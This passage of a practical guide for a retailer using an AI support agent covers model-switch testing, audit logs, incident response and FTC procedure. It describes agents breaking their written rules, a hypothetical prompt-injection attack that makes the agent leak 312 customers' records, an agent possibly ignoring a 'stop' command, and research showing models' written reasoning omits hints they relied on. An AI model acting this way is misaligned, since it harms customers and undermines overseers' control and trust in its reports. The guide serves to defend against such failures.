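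Even an upgrade from the same provider can require software changes, and the new model may not work reliably. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the model can call tools through only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, and that OpenAI published a migration guide. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers found the models got stuck in loops or ended tasks too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of those testers missed last-minute improvements.

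### Replaying 200 past complaints

The retailer can find out how a second model would treat its customers by giving the model complaints that the business has already settled. All figures in this example are invented.

1. **Choose the complaints.** The manager takes 150 at random from the past three months and adds 50 difficult ones, such as claims just outside the refund period, attempts at prompt injection and requests for another person's address.
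2. **Remove the customers.** An employee replaces names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones.
3. **Decide the right answers first.** Someone who knows the refund policy marks each case without seeing what either model did. The current model's past decisions are not a reliable answer key, because some of them were wrong.
4. **Set the limit.** Staff will take over if more than 5 per cent of refund decisions are wrong, or if any reply discloses something it should not.
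5. **Run both models** on the test system.

The retailer can use costs to help set its limit on wrong decisions. Employees would cost $200 a day to handle 60 complaints, and the average claim is $40. Five wrong payments a day, or 8.3 per cent of complaints, would cost as much as the employees. The retailer sets a lower limit of 5 per cent because wrongly refusing an honest customer can lose it more than the price of a kettle.

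| Result for 200 complaints | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decision | 194 | 187 |
| Paid when it should have refused | 3 | 9 |
| Refused when it should have paid | 3 | 4 |
| Replies with an improper disclosure | 0 | 1 |

The second model fails because it got 13 decisions wrong, or 6.5 per cent, and because it disclosed internal information. The restricted login blocked access to other people's records, but the model read a shopper an internal note, "possible refund fraud", from the shopper's own file. The engineer can stop the lookup from returning such notes and replace "be generous" with an exact rule. The next test needs 200 new complaints, because the revised instructions might work only on the cases that exposed the problem.

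A test of this size can't measure rare failures. If 200 complaints produce no improper disclosure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, which is almost one a day at 60 complaints a day, so the agent's permissions have to prevent the worst disclosures. A replay also can't show how a shopper would have responded to a different answer, so an employee should play the shopper in another 20 conversations.

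Running the complaints through a model costs $80 at 40 cents each, and marking them at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. The retailer should repeat the test when either model or the refund policy changes. If it has to switch models, employees should check all 60 complaints on the first day and take over the decisions once they find a fourth wrong one, because four errors in 60 is an error rate above 5 per cent.

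Greenberg Traurig adds that a company should check its promises to customers and its rules on data before it sends work to a substitute. The retailer can make these checks when it runs the test, while nobody is in a hurry.

### Whether a second provider doubles the exposure of customer data

A second provider is another company that could suffer a breach, receive a government demand or keep conversations longer than expected. This is a good reason not to split everyday traffic between two providers just to keep both connections in use.

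A standby provider needs no customer data until the day of the switch. The replay uses invented names, and the engineer can check the connection each week with an invented complaint. After a switch, new conversations go only to the second provider, and the first provider's copies expire on their usual schedule. For a while, two model providers hold customer data instead of one. But a complaint already passes through several other companies, so the total number of companies handling customer data much less than doubles.

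A thief could use the standby account's API key for weeks before anyone noticed, so the engineer should give the key a low spending limit and store it where no agent can read it. If the retailer already uses a cloud platform that processes the data itself, choosing the backup model there may avoid adding another company that handles the data.

Before switching providers, the retailer should also compare the second provider's retention period with its own privacy policy. If that provider keeps conversations longer than the policy states, the policy will become false as soon as the retailer sends it a customer complaint.

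## Keeping records, reporting incidents and answering a demand

Whichever model runs the agent, the retailer may have to explain a particular refund or a leaked address to a customer, an insurer or the FTC. To do so, it needs an audit trail that records who instructed the agent, what the agent was allowed to do and what it did.

### Whether the FTC requires logs

Ferguson remarked that audit trails showed supposedly runaway systems following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan infers from this a de facto federal standard under which businesses will need "immutable, instruction-level logs" to survive scrutiny under Section 5.

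No FTC rule requires an ordinary retailer to keep such logs. The Safeguards Rule comes closest, because it requires the lenders and other financial businesses it covers to log what authorised users do with customer information. The FTC can demand more of individual companies through orders. In 2025 it finalised an order against the web host GoDaddy, alleging that the company had not adequately logged and monitored security events. Missing logs can therefore count against a business after a breach, though GoDaddy hosts websites for millions of customers and the FTC alleged several other failings too.

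"Standard" is too strong a word for this. Zweifel-Keegan also reports that Ferguson rejects detailed compliance rules of the European kind, and a compulsory log format would be one. The column is more useful as practical advice. The FTC has to prove its case, and a retailer does not break Section 5 merely by lacking logs, but without them it would have little evidence to offer in its defence.

A good log might also contradict Ferguson. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but, as Brinsa points out, never exceeded the access it had. A full record of that night would support the company's complaint that the model broke those rules, but also an investigator's complaint about the access the company had given it.

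### One refund, fully recorded

The software around the agent should write the log, because every tool call and result passes through it. Suppose an office buys five kettles at $40 each and all of them leak. The retailer has adopted the $2,000 daily limit and requires an employee's approval for refunds above $100. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 10:14:08 to 10:21:40, Eastern |
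| Who gave the task | Customer 20417, signed in, through the website chat |
| Task | Refund for five leaking kettles; full text in transcript 48213 |
| Instructions in force | Refund policy version 14, approved by the customer service manager on 18 November |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5, agent settings version 31 |
| Permissions | Read customer 20417's orders; refund up to $200 at a time and $2,000 in any 24 hours |
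| Tool call 1, 10:14:11 | Fetch orders. Result: order 88106, five kettles, $200 |
| Tool call 2, 10:14:15 | Check courier. Result: delivered 24 November |
| Tool call 3, 10:14:22 | Request refund of $200. Result: held for approval |
| Approval | Employee 7 approved at 10:21:31 after viewing the order and photos |
| Outcome | Payment system sent $200 at 10:21:33, reference 77310; agent told the customer at 10:21:40 |

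If the refund turns out to be wrong, the manager can see whether the customer lied, the policy was unclear, the permissions were too wide or the employee approved it carelessly. Version numbers help most when the same error happens many times. On the night a faulty policy led to 600 wrong refunds, all 600 entries would carry the version number of the policy the employee saved at eight o'clock, so the manager could list them in a minute.

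The log should include actions that the payment system blocked. A blocked refund costs nothing, but 30 of them in an hour suggest that somebody is testing the agent.

A truly "immutable" log is hard to build, but the engineer can get close by sending each entry to a separate account where the agent's software can add records but not change or delete them. Once a week, an employee can compare the logged refunds with the payment company's list. A refund on that list with no matching log entry means either that the log has a gap or that something other than the agent is using its login.

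### Why an agent's explanation is not a log

An agent asked to explain its action, as PocketOS's was, can read the earlier conversation but has no record of the computation that led to the action, so its answer may be only a plausible guess.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, and the retailer should keep it if the provider supplies it, though it can still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but the payment company's record that $200 left the account doesn't depend on what a model writes.

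An investigator can still ask the agent for leads, but should cut off its access first. If the agent mentions a password in an old folder, for example, the investigator can check the folder for it.

### How long to keep the records

At 500 conversations a day, the retailer would collect 182,500 transcripts a year, containing complaints, photos and the occasional card number typed by mistake. A thief could use this information, and the FTC has objected to companies keeping data they don't need. A hacker stole some former customers' data from Blackbaud, which stores donors' data for charities, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had acted unfairly by keeping such data for years longer than necessary.

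Deleting records quickly is also risky, because a company may not notice an incident until months later. Anthropic's earliest break-ins went unnoticed in its logs for roughly three months, according to Brinsa. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no record of them left to review.

The retailer could keep the two kinds of record for different periods. Entries like the one above contain a customer number but no name or message, so it might keep them for two years. It might delete transcripts after 120 days, which is about as long as customers usually have to dispute a card payment. It would then hold about 60,000 transcripts at a time. No law sets these periods for the retailer, and another business might reasonably choose others. The retailer can look up whose customer number it is, so the number is still personal data and the privacy policy should mention both records.

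The retailer's lawyer may worry that a log would help the other side. Brinsa writes that investigators will want to know what a company knew, when it knew it and what it told customers in the meantime. An old entry showing a mistake the retailer had ignored would be damaging. But the retailer would also need the log to prove that a leak was small, and that benefit can far outweigh the risk.

### The first day of an incident

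Suppose the retailer had not yet restricted the agent's access to the customer database. At 9:10 on Tuesday 1 December 2026, an employee reading the agent's overnight conversations finds that a stranger used prompt injection to make it list customers' names, addresses and orders.

1. **Stop the agent.** The engineer switches off the software that connects the chat to the model, and employees take over. Typing "stop" into the chat isn't enough, because the agent might ignore it. Pending refunds need to stop as well.
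2. **Revoke its credentials.** The stranger may have obtained a token that works without the agent. The engineer saves a list of what each credential allowed, since some systems erase those details along with the credential, and then cancels all of them. If saving the list would take more than a few minutes, cancelling comes first.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The engineer turns off automatic deletion and copies the transcripts, the agent's log, the database's own access log and the instructions in force to an account that the agent could never reach. A note of who copied what, and when, will help if somebody later questions the copies. The manager also asks the provider in writing to keep its records, which it might otherwise delete within 30 days.
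4. **Establish what the agent reached.** Its login could open 40,000 records. The access log shows that it opened 312 during the stranger's conversation, and the transcript shows that it sent all 312 to the stranger. The engineer then searches earlier conversations for the same trick.
5. **Notify the people who need to know.** The insurer should hear the same day, because some cyber policies pay only for lawyers and investigators whom the insurer has approved.

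Notifying 312 customers at $5 each costs $1,560. Without the access log, the retailer might have to assume that the stranger obtained every customer's data and spend $200,000 notifying all 40,000.

### Notice deadlines

Every state has a breach notification law, and the law of the customer's home state normally applies. A retailer that ships nationwide may have to follow dozens of these laws. Some set a deadline in days, while others only require notice without unreasonable delay. The table gives two examples, along with other duties that could apply.

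| Source of the duty | When it applies | Deadline | If discovered on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law | Leak of specified data about a Californian | 30 days to tell the customer; if more than 500 Californians are affected, 15 more to tell the attorney general | 31 December for customers |
| Texas law | Leak of specified data about a Texan | 60 days to tell the customer; 30 to tell the attorney general if at least 250 Texans are affected | 30 January for customers |
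| Safeguards Rule | The business is a covered lender and the leak involves at least 500 consumers | 30 days to tell the FTC | 31 December |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | The business is listed on a stock exchange and the incident is material to investors | Four business days after the business decides that it is material | 11 December, if it decides on 7 December |
| Contract | A business customer's contract requires notice within, say, 72 hours | 72 hours | 9:10 on 4 December |

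The contract deadline comes first here, and a search of breach laws won't reveal it. The manager should now list the clauses that set such deadlines, including those in the agreements with the payment company and the insurer.

The stranger's 312 records might not trigger any statutory deadlines. State laws mostly cover a name combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number, or a card number with its security code. If one record included a chat where the customer had typed full card details, the retailer might owe notice to only that customer.

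312 is below the Safeguards Rule's reporting threshold of 500. However, the rule presumes that anyone who gained access to unencrypted customer information also acquired it, unless the business has reliable evidence to the contrary. A covered lender with no access log could have to report a leak of 40,000 records because it can't prove that fewer leaked.

The SEC rule covers accidents as well as attacks, so an agent's mistake could count as an incident. But for most listed companies, a leak of 312 addresses would not be material.

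### Undisclosed breaches and Section 5

Even if no deadline applies, the retailer should tell the 312 customers. One of them may be hiding from someone, and all of them could receive convincing fake emails about their orders. Not telling them also carries a legal risk. FTC staff argued in a 2022 blog post that a company can violate Section 5 by failing to disclose a breach when disclosure would have helped people protect themselves.

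That year the FTC brought a case against CafePress, an online seller of customised mugs and T-shirts. The FTC alleged that after a hacker stole customers' data in 2019, CafePress made users reset their passwords but told them only that it had updated its password policy. The company's former owner agreed to pay $500,000. The retailer would run a similar risk if it fixed the agent's login and announced "improvements to our assistant".

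According to Brinsa, Ferguson suggested in Austin that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. The suggestion fits some of this year's incidents better than others. OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images, some of which were still public when Axios reported the episode, and the users could ask for removal only if somebody told them. It is harder to identify a consumer injured by a failure to disclose when an agent breaks into another company's servers but takes no customer data.

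Ferguson was describing a possible use of existing powers, which the FTC has not yet tested against an AI developer. That use would change little for the retailer, because a business that hides a leak of its own customers' data can already face a Section 5 case.

### How likely a demand is, and the 2023 resolution

The FTC's investigation has grown since 14 October. On 26 October the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Curi had reported earlier in the month that the FTC planned to send demands to "third party AI organizations", but these need not include ordinary customers. The retailer is more likely to receive a demand because of complaints about its own agent or advertising.

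The FTC already has the authority to demand evidence in AI investigations. Before it can compel anyone to produce evidence, its commissioners must approve a resolution that describes the subject of the investigation. In November 2023 they approved a general resolution for AI that lasts ten years. It covers products and services that use AI, or that someone claims were produced with AI or can detect it, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. Staff therefore don't need a new resolution for each AI case, and a single commissioner can issue a demand under the existing one.

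A shop's support agent is a service that uses AI, so the resolution is broad enough to cover the retailer, but it places no duties on the retailer until a demand arrives. Olsen, a former FTC official quoted by the IAPP, says a demand must first clear the head of the bureau and a commissioner's office, so the FTC does not issue one arbitrarily.

### The dates after a demand arrives

Suppose a courier delivers a demand to the retailer on Monday 4 January 2027, with documents due by 3 February. The periods below come from *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the eCFR's *Miscellaneous Rules*, counting starts on the next business day, and a deadline on a weekend or holiday moves to the following business day.

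| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The demand arrives, and the retailer stops deleting relevant records |
| 19 January | Last day to meet FTC staff; the 14th day, 18 January, is Martin Luther King Jr. Day |
| 25 January | Last day to petition the FTC to limit or withdraw the demand; the 20th day is a Sunday |
| 3 February | Documents are due |
| 8 March | Last day for the FTC to rule on a petition filed on 25 January; the 40th day is a Saturday |

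If the FTC had set a deadline of fewer than 20 days for the documents, the petition would have been due before that deadline. The FTC can change its rules, so the retailer should confirm each deadline with FTC staff in the first phone call.

### The legal hold

A legal hold is an instruction to stop destroying anything that might be relevant. According to the FTC's guidance for small businesses, it covers even documents the retailer believes it can lawfully withhold. The engineer has to suspend the deletion of transcripts after 120 days. The manager has to tell employees to keep messages about the agent, including any in personal accounts, and ask the chat software vendor to do the same.

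The hold will add 500 transcripts a day to the 60,000 already stored, making the retailer a better target for thieves. The retailer can ask FTC staff whether a sample would be enough, but it should keep everything until they agree in writing. Its privacy policy allows for this because it says the retailer's AI provider may keep conversations longer for legal reasons, but the retailer should add the same warning about its own copies.

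### Meeting the staff and narrowing the request

The retailer must bring somebody who understands its records to the meeting, in this case the engineer. Olsen warns that the two weeks before the meeting involve a lot of work, including interviews and a search for the key documents. A business can respond without a lawyer, but one is worth paying for because of the later steps.

The meeting is also the time to ask whether the FTC is investigating the retailer or somebody else. If the investigation concerns the provider, FTC staff may be satisfied with the contract and a few emails.

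Suppose the demand covers every conversation the agent has had. Reading 60,000 transcripts for privileged or sensitive material, at two minutes each, would take 2,000 hours and cost $50,000 at $25 an hour. A random sample of 500 would take about 17 hours. The retailer could offer the sample with the agent's full log, every version of its instructions and the file on the December incident. Agency staff often have good reason to accept, because they have to read the material too.

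A senior FTC official must approve any agreement in writing. According to the FTC's 2025 guidance, staff will also ask the retailer to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit for bringing a case.

The retailer can't black out its customers' names without first agreeing with FTC staff on how to handle personal data, because the rules require complete documents unless the instructions allow otherwise. It may withhold legal advice, but it can't withhold the agent's log as legal advice just because it sent the log to a lawyer. It must list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and reason for withholding it.

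### Petitions and court enforcement

If talks fail, the retailer can file a petition of up to 5,000 words. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the FTC will consider only objections the retailer raised at the meeting. Filing on time pauses the deadline only for the disputed requests. If the retailer objects to the request for every transcript, its contract and advertisements are still due on 3 February.

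A petition also makes the investigation public, which is a strong reason for a small business not to file one. The retailer can ask the FTC to keep parts confidential, but it has to file a redacted public version at the same time. If it marks the petition "Confidential" and doesn't include the public version, the FTC will reject the filing and the original deadline will still apply.

A petition against a demand is unlikely to succeed. In a comment to another agency, the FTC noted that courts must enforce a demand if the information is "reasonably relevant" and not unduly burdensome to produce. The FTC rejected a petition from Leader Automotive Group, a car dealer, and later asked a court to enforce the demand (papers collected by Cole, Kraver and Nash, 2025). A petition makes sense if a request would cost the retailer tens of thousands of dollars and FTC staff refuse to narrow it, but it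 makes little sense as a way to gain time.

### Sworn answers and confidentiality

Somebody at the retailer must swear that it has produced everything the demand requires. That statement could turn out to be false if the engineer later finds a forgotten folder of logs. The FTC points to a case in which a court sanctioned Amazon for wrongfully withholding documents and cited an inaccurate certificate that a company lawyer had signed. The manager should keep a list of every system searched and tell FTC staff promptly about anything that turns up late.

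If the FTC wants testimony from the retailer, the retailer chooses who will speak for it, and that person's answers bind the company. The engineer, if chosen, would have to prepare to testify about what the whole company knows, including why the manager approved version 14 of the refund policy. The hearing is normally closed to the public, and a lawyer can attend.

The FTC keeps the retailer's documents confidential under the same rules that protect material submitted by OpenAI and Anthropic. It won't announce the investigation to customers or the press, though it may tell potential witnesses, who could include the provider or a former employee. The retailer should check whether its insurance policy requires notice of a government demand, since it could lose coverage for legal fees if it reports late.

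FTC staff aim to give an update within six months of a complete response, but they may also stop communicating. If nobody tells the retailer that the case has closed, its duty to preserve records for the FTC ends 12 months after the staff's last written message. For example, if that message arrives on 1 June 2027, the duty lasts until June 2028. Another email from staff before then would restart the 12 months.
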